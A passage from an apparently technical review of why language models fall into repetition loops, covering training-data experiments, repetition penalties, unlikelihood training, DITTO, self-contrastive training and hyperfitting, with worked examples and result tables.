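Li and colleagues sorted the text in each of five collections by how repetitive it was, divided it into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and the rate of repetition in that output was more than ten times the rate in the training text.

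Sorting texts by how repetitive they are may also sort them by subject or style. Li and colleagues therefore developed repetition dropout, which keeps all the training text but randomly hides repeated phrases from the network's attention. The network still has to predict every word, but it often can't use an earlier appearance of the phrase to do so. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens.

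| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated word pairs in greedy output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | |

Hiding repeated phrases worked far better than hiding random tokens, and the results were similar on legal documents and web pages. Li and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the data is responsible. But the experiment supports the explanation based on copying inside the network just as well, because repetition dropout leaves the data unchanged and stops the network from learning to use it for copying. The two explanations are compatible. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed.

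The last column of the table shows that the network predicts human text less well without copying. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs to see where copying helps. Nearly half were grammatical, about a quarter were set expressions such as "pair of", and another quarter concerned the topic of the passage, like "generals" in an article about military uniforms. When they hid the pairs' earlier appearances from a normally trained GPT-2, only the topic words became noticeably less probable.

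### Do larger or tuned models copy less?

Larger models repeat themselves less, but the improvement levels off. Li and colleagues found that repetition in greedy output from OPT, a family of openly released models, fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Mahaut and Franzon saw a similar pattern in smaller models. In the Pythia family, 99% of openings led to loops at 70 million parameters, 82% at 1.4 billion and 83% at 6.9 billion.

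Chatbots loop much less often than these models, and instruction tuning is an obvious possible reason. Li and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of instructions: the widely used Alpaca collection, a set they had built from Wikitext-103, and a mix of the two.

| Tuning data | Repeated pairs in the data | Repeated pairs in greedy output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.8% |
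| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikitext-103 | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikitext-103 | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text made the model more repetitive, so the instruction format doesn't prevent loops by itself. A plausible reason that tuning on Alpaca reduced repetition is that its examples contain little of it, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

### The same training text with different loops

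Training text does not fully determine how a model loops. In Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 models, models of similar size trained on the same text looped differently. The gap between Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M is one example. Four models of two recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, were also trained on that text, and at most 1% of their paths ended in a self-repeating token, compared with 46% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

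The difference between the families also held across model sizes. The figure stayed above 36% in Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and never exceeded about 5% in GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the paths reach, and that something in the trained network determines whether that token then repeats. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, so the general type of network can't explain the difference. The training schedule, the division of text into tokens and the order of the data may all have differed.

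Vera Zúñiga also compared two versions of Pythia-410M, one of which was trained on a copy of the collection with most duplicate documents removed. The figures were 46% and 43%. The small difference is weak evidence against the data account, because the smaller collection ran out before training finished, so that model was trained on much of its text twice.

The census is still weak evidence about loops in ordinary use, because the models received only two tokens at a time and had no prompt. A nine-token prompt could move the measure across most of its range. Among the families trained on this collection, only Pythia had paths that often ended in a self-repeating token. The results suggest that networks trained on the same text can develop different tendencies, though they don't overturn Li and colleagues' training experiments.

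### Is copying a goal or an inference?

Self-reinforcement fits the preference hypothesis, because a loop is very easy text and becomes easier with each copy, but an accurate predictor with no preference would show it too. Suppose one text in 100,000 is repetitive, such as a chant or a faulty web page, and in these texts an exact copy follows each sentence 95% of the time. In all other texts, this happens 0.02% of the time, as in Wikitext-103. The predictor must infer which kind of text it is reading, and each repeat is evidence for the repetitive kind, in which another repeat is likely.

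| Repeats so far | Probability that the text is the repetitive kind | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 95.0% |

After ten repeats, a reader would expect an eleventh. The numbers in this example are invented, but the probability of another repeat rises and then levels off, as it did in Xu and colleagues' measurements. If a decoder produced the copies, they are misleading evidence, but the network can still make the same inference because nothing in the input shows where they came from.

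Greedy decoding can produce a first repeat, even though repeats are very rare in human writing, because it picks the most probable token at each position, however improbable the whole sentence is. If all 15 tokens of a repeated sentence had a probability of 0.57, the whole sentence would have a probability of about 0.02%, but greedy decoding would still write it every time. A network with accurate probabilities could therefore loop constantly under greedy decoding and almost never under plain sampling, which is roughly how GPT-2 behaved.

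When Vaidya and colleagues and Li and colleagues interfered with copying, their models became worse at predicting human text. Removing a preference for repetition should have made them better, so most of the copying must have been useful. But both methods were crude and would have removed useful copying along with any excess. After Xu and colleagues trained their network with DITTO, a method that penalises artificially repeated sentences, its perplexity on human text fell slightly, from 25.7 to 24.3, so some of its original copying was probably excessive.

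Excessive copying still isn't the same as a preference for predictable text, which would also favour new tokens that lead to something predictable. None of these experiments tested for that effect. They also didn't compare a network's probability of another repeat with how often human texts repeat a sentence again after already repeating it several times. That comparison would show directly how much of the copying is a mistake.

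## What do repetition penalties fix, and what do they leave in place?

Each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more probable, so a decoder could prevent loops by lowering the probability of tokens already in the text. Repetition penalties do this by adjusting the network's scores before the decoder picks a token, without changing the weights.

### Blocking repeated phrases

The bluntest method forbids repetition outright. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, built a system that summarised news articles. They noticed that human summaries in their two collections almost never contained the same trigram, a run of three tokens, twice. During beam search, they therefore applied a simple rule:

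p(token) = 0 if the token would complete a trigram already in the summary

Blocking repeated trigrams works well for short news summaries. In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2017), it raised ROUGE-1, a measure of the words a summary shares with a human one, by 2.86 points. Letting the network look back over its own output added only another 0.51, probably because it addressed the same problem.

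But if each word is one token, the rule allows "Bank of England" to appear only once in a summary. *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) reports that a similar rule for selecting whole sentences helps with news but can lower scores on scientific papers. A plausible reason is that papers have to repeat their technical terms.

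### Dividing the score

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced a softer penalty that is still in wide use. They wanted a decoder that would answer factual questions reliably. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives "Canberra" the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong city. Greedy decoding picks the right one, but it loops in longer texts. Their compromise was to decode almost greedily while dividing the score of every token that has already appeared:

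p(token) ∝ exp(x / (T × I))

Here x is the token's score and T is the temperature. I is the penalty strength θ if the token has already appeared, and 1 otherwise. Keskar and colleagues recommend a θ of about 1.2.

Suppose a looping token has a score of 12 and its best rival, a new token, has 6. Dividing the looping token's score by a penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 10, so the token still wins. If it had started at 7, it would fall to 5.8 and lose. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) gives the general condition for positive scores: greedy decoding switches to the new token if the gap between the two scores is less than x × (1 − 1/θ), where x is the looping token's original score and θ is the penalty. With θ = 1.2, this limit is 2 points for a score of 12 and 1.17 for a score of 7.

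The penalty divides a repeated token's score by the same number after fifty copies as after one, while self-reinforcement widens the gap between that token's score and those of its alternatives. The penalty is therefore most likely to work early, before the network assigns high probability to continuing the loop.

### Why negative scores need separate handling

Token scores can be negative, and dividing −6 by a penalty of 1.2 gives −5, which makes the token more probable. After someone reported this in 2019, Hugging Face changed its software to multiply negative scores by the penalty instead, so −6 becomes −7.2.

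Hollows shows that this repair is also flawed. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities, but it can change which token wins after the penalty. Subtracting 10 from the scores of 7 and 6 gives −3 and −4. The penalty then turns −3 into −3.6, so the looping token wins, although it lost before the subtraction.

To measure the effect, Hollows ran each of five models twice, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two outputs were identical without a penalty, but 58% to 96% of the tokens differed with θ = 1.3. These percentages overstate the number of separate changes, because two texts stay different once they diverge. Still, in four of the models the first difference typically came within ten tokens. The same setting can therefore be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

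Converting the scores to log-probabilities before applying the penalty removes this dependence. The penalty then raises the probability of each token already used to the power θ, which has little effect when the looping token's probability is close to 1. If that token has a probability of 0.99 and its best rival 0.005, θ would have to exceed 527 to make greedy decoding choose the rival. Hollows found that loops produced by GPT-2 required values in the thousands.

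### Subtracting from the score

Many commercial services subtract a fixed amount instead, which avoids the problem of where zero lies. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for two such penalties:

new score = score − count × frequency penalty − presence penalty

The count is how many times the token has already appeared, and the presence penalty applies only if the count is at least one. OpenAI suggests values of 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably lower quality. The table shows the effect of each kind of penalty on the looping token, whose rival still has a score of 6.

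| Penalty | Looping token at 12 | Looping token at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Division, θ = 1.2 | 10, wins | 5.8, loses |
| Presence, 1.5 | 10.5, wins | 5.5, loses |
| Frequency, 0.5, after 4 appearances | 10, wins | 5, loses |
| Frequency, 0.5, after 13 appearances | 5.5, loses | 0.5, loses |

The frequency penalty eventually overcomes any fixed gap, but it also grows for words that every long text needs. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tried a value of 0.3 on QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. At that value, a token loses 30 points after 100 appearances. On a competition mathematics problem, the model repeated one token until its penalty became too large, then moved on to another and repeated the cycle.

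### Penalising sequences instead of tokens

A penalty on single tokens treats "the" in a new sentence exactly like "the" in the fifth copy of an old one. Ginart and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that detects repeated sequences. They based it on LZ77, a compression method from 1977 that replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy. At each step, the decoder calculates how many bits each possible token would add to the compressed text, and favours tokens that add more:

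new score = score + α × added bits

They set α to 0.15 and searched a window of 512 earlier tokens. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Possible next token | Added bits | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the window | log₂(128,000), about 17 | +2.5 |
| In the window, n tokens back, but not continuing a repeated sequence | log₂(n), from 0 to 9 | 0 to +1.35 |
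| Continuing a sequence of m tokens that also occurs d tokens back | log₂(1 + (d − m − 1) / (m × d)) − 1, from −1 to 0 | −0.15 to 0 |

Ginart and colleagues tested the penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using science and mathematics questions with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The penalty reduced loops to practically zero, even with greedy decoding, and did not lower accuracy. The best setting of the dividing penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty did much worse.

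This penalty can change the gap between two tokens' scores by at most 2.7 points, which is too little to reverse a lead of 12 to 6. It probably works by steering the text away from repetition while the lead is still small. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might interfere with a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times.

### Damage to data and code

Harmless repetition is much more common than that example suggests. JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, repeats the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to produce JSON that followed 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. That fell to 95.5% with θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models, and to 23% with θ = 1.3. Most of the outputs still valid at 1.3 followed specifications with no required fields, which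 leave little punctuation to get wrong.

Repetition penalties can also damage code, which has to reuse the same symbols. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) warns that blocking symbols such as "=" and "(" after their first use would be extremely harmful. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage from the dividing penalty in one of Google's Gemma 4 models. With θ = 1.3, 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust program ran to the maximum length with worsening syntax. After using the command "writeln!", the model began writing "writable!", which doesn't exist. It also changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unaffected, and a larger Gemma model could handle even 1.3.

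### A penalty in production

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a deployed system that explains banking software code. The system writes out business rules, lists the methods that each piece of code calls, and draws flowcharts in PlantUML, a diagram language. A normal run took 28 minutes. In at least three-quarters of runs, the model got stuck and kept writing until it reached its token limit, and the run took 40 to 160 minutes.

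The model looped differently in each task. When listing business rules, it gave the genuine ones and then cycled through near-copies of the last few. In the lists of methods it repeated a single name, and in the flowcharts it repeated "endif", the line that closes a condition. Wang and colleagues tried a presence penalty and also trained the model to prefer correct outputs over ones containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 copies.

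| Repeated output | Loops before | With a presence penalty of 1.2 | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 13–30% | 0% | 0% |
| Method names | 60% | Not effective | 2% |
| "endif" lines | 45% | Not effective | 0% |

Each test set had only 25 to 30 cases, and the percentages seem approximate, since 2% of 25 cases is half a case. For the business rules, a presence penalty of 2 also eliminated loops but lowered the human quality score by 5%.

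Wang and colleagues don't explain why the penalty failed on the other two tasks, but it may have been too small. Subtracting 1.2 from a token's score divides its odds by about 3.3. If "endif" starts with a probability of 0.99, it still has about 0.97 after the penalty, so greedy decoding picks it again. A penalty large enough to stop the loop might also block correct "endif" lines, because a flowchart with several conditions needs several of them. The list of rules was perhaps easier to fix because ending the list was already nearly as likely as adding another rule.

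Beam search with five candidates stopped all three kinds of loop, but only with a setting that ends the search once five complete texts exist. With that setting, none of 20 runs got stuck, compared with 6 of 10 without it and 17 of 22 under greedy decoding. A text that loops until the token limit is never complete, so the setting probably helped by favouring texts that had ended.

### What developers now recommend

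Ginart and colleagues write that recent chat models mostly need no repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, because their training has improved. Documentation for some openly released models still recommends one. For Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, the Qwen team tells users who encounter endless repetition to set the presence penalty to 1.5. AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B*, a copy of the documentation for a 2026 model, lists the same value for general tasks in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before answering.

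For Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, the Qwen team recommends a presence penalty of 0 in thinking mode, including for coding, and 1.5 only when the model answers directly. The team leaves the dividing penalty off in every mode and warns that a higher presence penalty can occasionally make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The mixing may happen because a word's translation is a different token, which carries no penalty.

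### Repetition in new words

Even with a penalty on repeated tokens, a model can repeat itself in different words. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a discussion on an Nvidia forum, one user describes the model finishing a large file, rejecting it and starting again several times. With a dividing penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.4, the model seemed stable at first, but the repetition returned after about 30,000 tokens. This is one person's account, and some of the repetition was exact, such as using the same tool with the same parameters.

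Lazaridis and colleagues saw something similar after they edited Gemma 4 models to suppress loops, which included both exact repetition and numbered lists whose entries had collapsed into a single answer. The edits changed less than 0.1% of the neurons or other components of the kind they targeted. When they allowed longer answers, the remaining failures in the two larger models shifted towards what they call doom looping, in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing and correcting a fact it can't recall. This is only a parallel, because they changed the weights and used no penalty, but it suggests that some loops begin because the model has no good way to finish the task, and that stopping it from copying doesn't help it recall the missing fact.

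### Would a preference survive a penalty?

The size of the dividing penalty depends on the token's current score, but no single-token penalty depends on how predictable the later text would be. These penalties also apply only to tokens that have already appeared. If a strong preference for predictable text were causing the loops, a penalty on copying should push the model towards other highly predictable text, such as a memorised legal notice, which may contain few repeated phrases.

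In the successful cases, though, the banking model wrote usable lists of rules, and the reasoning models answered questions as accurately as before. Interrupting the copying was enough to stop those loops without removing any preference from the weights. A weak preference could still have gone unnoticed, because neither study checked whether the penalised text was unusually predictable.

The Lempel-Ziv penalty comes closer to penalising predictability, because it favours tokens that are hard to compress. But its compressor can predict text only from matches in the recent window, so it would treat the legal notice as new.

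QwQ-32B switched to repeating a new token whenever the frequency penalty on the old one grew too large. This looks more like a preference for repetition, but copying explains it just as well. By then the penalty had made many common words unusable, so the model could hardly write ordinary sentences, and copying would have made any token that happened to repeat more probable again.

The failures also show that a penalty doesn't change how the network responds to copies. Once a few get through, the network can become so confident in the next copy that a moderate penalty can't prevent it. Much of that confidence is justified, as the broken JSON shows. A token count can't distinguish an "endif" that closes a real condition from the fifteenth in a row that closes nothing. The network has information about which conditions are still open, and the banking model learned to stop adding the extra lines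 when its training included examples of the mistake.

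## Is the training objective to blame?

The banking model stopped looping after training that included examples of the mistake, with no change to the decoder. After a similar success, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argued much more broadly in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) that sampling and penalties only hide the fault, and that a primary cause is the likelihood objective, the standard training goal of minimising the surprisal of the next token in human text.

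Researchers who blame the training objective give two reasons. The objective rewards a network for giving the right token a high probability, not for ranking it first, but greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. The network is also trained only to predict the next token after human-written text, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own errors.

Their network had the same design as the one that wrote the crater passage and was also trained on Wikitext-103. When it continued Wikipedia passages greedily, 43% of the four-word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Given a sentence about a song with lyrics in French and Spanish, it added Italian and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

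### Penalising words the passage has already used

Unlikelihood training adds a second penalty to the usual one:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(candidate))

The sum covers a set of negative candidates, tokens that the network should give a lower probability, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the token-level version, the candidates are all the tokens earlier in the passage except the correct next one. If the passage so far is "I love oranges. I love" and the next word is "apples", the candidates are "I", "love", "oranges" and the full stop. With α = 1, the extra penalty for "oranges" is 0.15 bits if the network gives it a probability of 0.1, 1.32 bits at 0.6 and 6.64 bits at 0.99.

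Training reduces the loss by adjusting the tokens' raw scores. The table shows the relative size of these adjustments if "apples" has a probability of 0.2, "oranges" 0.6, and "pears", which the passage hasn't used, 0.2.

| Token | Probability | Adjustment in ordinary training | Adjustment with unlikelihood, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| apples (correct) | 0.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| oranges (candidate) | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
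| pears | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Ordinary training lowers the score of each wrong token in proportion to its probability. The new penalty doubles this reduction for "oranges". Because "oranges" has more than half the probability, the penalty also raises the score of "pears", another wrong token.

Accurate probabilities no longer minimise this loss. Suppose that "oranges" comes next in 60% of such passages and "apples" in 40%. With the ordinary loss, the best prediction for "oranges" is 0.6. With unlikelihood and α = 1, the penalty for giving "oranges" probability doubles whenever "apples" comes next, and the best prediction falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 2 × 0.4), or 0.43. Unlikelihood training would therefore reduce repetition even in a network with accurate probabilities, so its success doesn't show that the original probabilities were wrong.

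### Training on the network's own loops

Human text contains hardly any loops, so the token-level penalty rarely applies to one. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. The network is given 50 tokens of a training passage and generates the next 100 greedily. Each generated token that belongs to a repeated sequence then incurs a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigned to that token. About half the updates used this penalty, and the rest used the original training loss. This additional training took only 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 in the original training.

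| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated four-word sequences, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | |

The sequence-level penalty also worked on a medium-sized GPT-2 that was already trained, cutting repetition under greedy decoding from 50.6% to 4.2%. Further ordinary training on the same Wikipedia text only reduced it to 46.0%, so the penalty was responsible for nearly all of the improvement. However, the penalty made perplexity worse, at 18.5 compared with 15.8 without it.

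Welleck and colleagues also asked people which of two continuations seemed more natural. Crowdworkers preferred the network trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. They preferred it to nucleus sampling from the ordinary network in only 59%, and that difference was not statistically significant. Language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling in 83%, but they made only 36 comparisons. Kulikov (2022), whose dissertation *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation* covers the same experiments, reports that crowdworkers preferred human writing to the best unlikelihood network's text in 64% of comparisons.

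Another experiment makes it harder to say why the method works. Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in each continuation instead of the repeated ones. With sequence-level training alone, repetition under greedy decoding still fell from 42.9% to 25.3%. This may be because many randomly chosen tokens will belong to a loop anyway when a network loops this often. Penalising 90% of the tokens had almost no effect on greedy decoding.

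### What the most probable word hides

Welleck and colleagues also tried to show that the network's probabilities were wrong before it had written anything. They gave it human text and recorded its most probable next word at each position. Of these words, 62% had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the words that people actually wrote next. They found this especially concerning because predicting the next word is what likelihood training is for.

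But even an accurate network can show such a gap. Suppose the next word is "the" with probability 0.4 and otherwise one of 60 nouns, each with probability 0.01, and only "the" has appeared before. The most probable word is then always a repeat, although people would write one only 40% of the time.

The same effect could produce the figures that Welleck and colleagues found even if all of the network's probabilities were exactly right. Suppose the most probable word is old at 62% of positions, where old words have a total probability of 0.65, and new at the other 38%, where old words have a total probability of 0.23. People would then write an old word 0.62 × 0.65 + 0.38 × 0.23, or 49%, of the time.

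A fairer comparison would draw the next word from the distribution, and an appendix to the paper has figures that come close to this. On the test set, the most probable word was a repeat 62.7% of the time. This fell to 59.7% for a word drawn from the top three and 51.1% for one drawn from the top 50, while the human figure was 48.7%. Sampling from the top 50 therefore removed most of the gap, even though it still excludes the rare words that are least likely to be repeats. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 gave 46.2%, but that figure may be less reliable, because p = 0.3 gave only 33.9%, which is strange for a setting so close to greedy decoding.

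*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) reports a similar difference for a medium-sized GPT-2. The model's most probable word was a repeat 48.9% of the time, compared with 37.3% for a word chosen by plain sampling.

The most probable words also included about 40% fewer distinct words than the human text, but this has the same explanation. A rare word is seldom the most probable one at any position, even if the network gives it exactly the right probability.

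A better argument from Welleck and colleagues is that two networks with the same perplexity can produce very different text. In the first table of results, ordinary training and sequence-level unlikelihood have almost the same perplexity, but the network with ordinary training repeats itself three times as much under greedy decoding. Perplexity on human text is a poor measure of what a network does after the same sentence has appeared three times, because people rarely write such passages. If these passages account for one position in a million, 5 extra bits of surprisal at each of them would raise the average loss by only 0.000005 bits. Likelihood training may therefore do little to correct a network that gives repetition too much probability, without being the cause of the error.

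### Rewarding variety and making repeats fade

Later researchers looked for more precise ways to train repetition away. Lagutin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a list of negative candidates. The network writes a batch of continuations, and each gets a reward, R, equal to 1 minus its share of repeated four-token sequences. The loss for a continuation is:

loss = −(R − average R) × average log p(token)

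If two continuations have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, training raises the probability of the tokens in the first, which scored above the average of 0.7, and lowers the probability of those in the second. When Lagutin and colleagues combined this reward training with ordinary and unlikelihood updates, greedy repetition in a small GPT-2 fell to 0.5%, compared with 5.6% for unlikelihood training without the reward, and perplexity was almost the same. Giving one reward to the whole text worked better than rewarding individual tokens.

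This reward can change a token's probability based on the text that follows it, so it encourages the network to avoid words that lead to loops. Ordinary training on human text provides no incentive to seek or avoid such words on that basis.

DITTO, the method that Xu and colleagues developed after measuring self-reinforcement, targets the network's response to copies. They repeated a sentence from the training data until it filled the network's input, and then trained the network to give each token a lower probability in every new copy:

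loss = −log(1 − | p(token in this copy) − λ × p(token in the previous copy) |)

They set λ to 0.5 for open-ended text. If a token had a probability of 0.8 in the previous copy, the loss is lowest when it has 0.4 in this one. The training program treats the earlier probability as fixed, so only changing the later one can reduce the loss. Half the updates were ordinary ones on real text, which preserves useful copying of names and set phrases.

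| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Repeated sentences, greedy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | |

Unlikelihood training removed more of the repetition than DITTO, but Xu and colleagues found that it usually produced text that had little to do with the opening. DITTO's text was closer to human writing on MAUVE, and human judges preferred it in 65% of comparisons.

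Xu and colleagues then repeated their original experiment on the newly trained networks. After unlikelihood training, a repeated sentence still became more probable with almost every copy, but after DITTO its probability dropped quickly. Unlikelihood training had made loops much rarer without removing self-reinforcement, presumably because the network seldom produced the first few copies.

### Networks learn to copy early

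Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, suggest that networks learn simple repetitive patterns before more varied ones, so a network whose training stops too soon will repeat itself too much. They trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, the token the model ranked most probable had already appeared in the passage. That share fell as training continued.

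The 90% figure doesn't necessarily mean the network had learned to copy, though. A network that had learned only which words are common would predict "the" or a comma everywhere, and most passages already contain both.

Their remedy, self-contrastive training, uses an early version of the network as an example of what to avoid. They trained GPT-2 for one pass through the data, saved a frozen copy, and continued training with this loss:

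loss = −log softmax(new scores + w × early scores)[correct token]

The weight w is 4 where the early network predicts a repeat but the correct token is new, and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the early network scores "the" 2 points above the correct word, "crater". The formula multiplies that lead by 4, so the new network has to score "crater" more than 8 points above "the" for "crater" to rank first in the sum. The new network therefore learns to counteract the early network's mistake.

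On Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of greedily chosen tokens that had appeared in the previous 16 tokens from 41% to 23%, close to the 17% in human text. The share that had appeared in the previous 128 tokens was still 62%, compared with 46% in human text. Guan and Huang acknowledge that the network could still fall into loops.

They also trained GPT-2 on three sets of 20,000 examples with the ordinary loss. When the examples were normal Wikipedia passages, 60% of the greedy continuations ended in a loop. When each example consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, 96% did. When the sentences were unrelated and any five in a row shared almost no words, only 1.67% did.

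The likelihood objective was the same each time, so it can't explain the difference between 1.67% and 96%. Vera Zúñiga notes that Li and colleagues, who developed repetition dropout, believe unlikelihood training works because it penalises repetition in the data. This is plausible for the token-level penalty, which applies to human text, but less convincing for the sequence-level penalty, which applies to text the network generated.

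### Hyperfitting

Guan and Huang noticed that training for longer reduced repetition, although it made the text less coherent. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, took this much further with large, already trained models. They tuned each model on the same 2,000 short extracts from fiction, 20 times over, until it could predict them almost perfectly. Engineers normally avoid this because a model that memorises a small dataset gets worse at predicting other text. These models did get much worse at it, but the text they produced with greedy decoding improved dramatically.

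The table shows each model before and after hyperfitting. Variety is the number of different tokens among the last 96 in a continuation, as a percentage of those 96. It was 74% for the human originals. The last column shows how often judges rated the continuation at least as good as the human one.

| Model | Perplexity on human text | Variety | At least as good as human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 245 → 467 | 17% → 60% | 5% → 34% |
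| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 34 → 545 | 32% → 61% | 17% → 45% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 36 → 389 | 35% → 63% | 26% → 43% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 29 → 255 | 51% → 62% | 34% → 52% |

The models weren't just copying the extracts. Fewer than 2% of the continuations shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the extracts. When Carlsson and colleagues stopped the models from continuing any five-token sequence found in the extracts, the ratings hardly changed.

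Hyperfitting used the ordinary likelihood loss, with no penalty for repetition, so likelihood training doesn't always lead to loops. But the result supports the complaint that the objective puts too little weight on which token ranks first. A token with a surprisal below 1 bit has a probability above 0.5, so it must be the most probable one. At the 3.7 bits per token that Llama 3.1 8B averaged on human text, the correct token can easily rank below a bad one. When the loss is close to zero, the correct token nearly always has to come first. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that training to such a low loss teaches a model to rank good tokens first, and that this skill carries over to new text.

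They also hyperfitted an image-generation model that had been producing repetitive visual patterns. Its pictures improved, and they concluded that repetition in human language can't be the cause. However, photographs also contain repetition, such as areas of sky or grass, so the training data could still be responsible.

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether hyperfitting has the same effect as a low temperature, since hyperfitted models are very confident. They lowered the original TinyLlama's temperature until its entropy matched that of the hyperfitted version. Repeats still made up 60% of its two-token sequences, compared with 14% for the hyperfitted model. Under greedy decoding, this result was almost certain, because temperature never changes which token ranks first.

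The hyperfitted model picked the original model's first choice at 61% of steps. At 26% it picked a token that the original had ranked second to tenth, and at 13% one ranked lower. The researchers then tested whether it had simply learned to favour certain words. They took the 500 tokens that had risen most in rank and raised their scores in the original model by various multiples of the average increase. Every multiple made repetition worse, so the changes from hyperfitting must depend on the context.

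The network's internal state changed most in the final layer and little in the early layers. This suggests hyperfitting may leave much of the copying machinery intact and mostly change how the network uses its output. A more direct test would be to feed repeated sentences to a hyperfitted model, as Xu and colleagues did with theirs. Hyperfitting also doesn't always reduce repetition much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, full hyperfitting reduced repeated pairs only from 66% to 65%, although training small add-on modules in the last five layers reduced them to 21%.

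Hyperfitting also shows that very predictable text need not be repetitive. On human text, Llama 3.1 8B gave its most probable token an average probability of 48% before hyperfitting and 74% afterwards. In one example, the hyperfitted model gave almost no probability to the word "Manchester", but once that word had appeared, it gave "United" 93%. Greedy text from such a model should have very low surprisal, yet it rarely loops. This doesn't rule out a preference for predictable text, because a model that gives high probability to one token at almost every step can keep surprisal low without looping.

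### A habit, an error or a goal

Suppose three networks loop equally often. One copies out of habit, another overestimates how often people repeat themselves, and the third favours predictable text. Sequence-level unlikelihood training should reduce the loops in all three, because it lowers the probability of repeated tokens whatever the cause, so its success doesn't identify the cause. The speed of the repair is also weak evidence, since brief training could break a habit or suppress one way of pursuing a goal.

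The text a network writes after the training is better evidence. A network that still favoured predictable text could replace loops with common words and stock phrases. After Welleck and colleagues used both penalties, the number of different words in the greedy continuations rose from 10,800 to 15,400, and rare words became more frequent. With beam search, the number reached 19,100, close to the 19,800 in human text. A strong preference for predictable text should have had the opposite effect. Vocabulary is only a rough guide, since a memorised passage can be full of rare words and still be easy to predict. Comparing the entropy of plainly sampled text before and after the training would be a better test.

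Xu and colleagues found that networks had mostly stopped looping after unlikelihood training, but each copy of a sentence still raised the probability they assigned to another copy. If self-reinforcement can remain in the weights after the loops have gone, a goal could also remain after the behavior it produced has gone.

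## What do contrastive search and contrastive decoding show?

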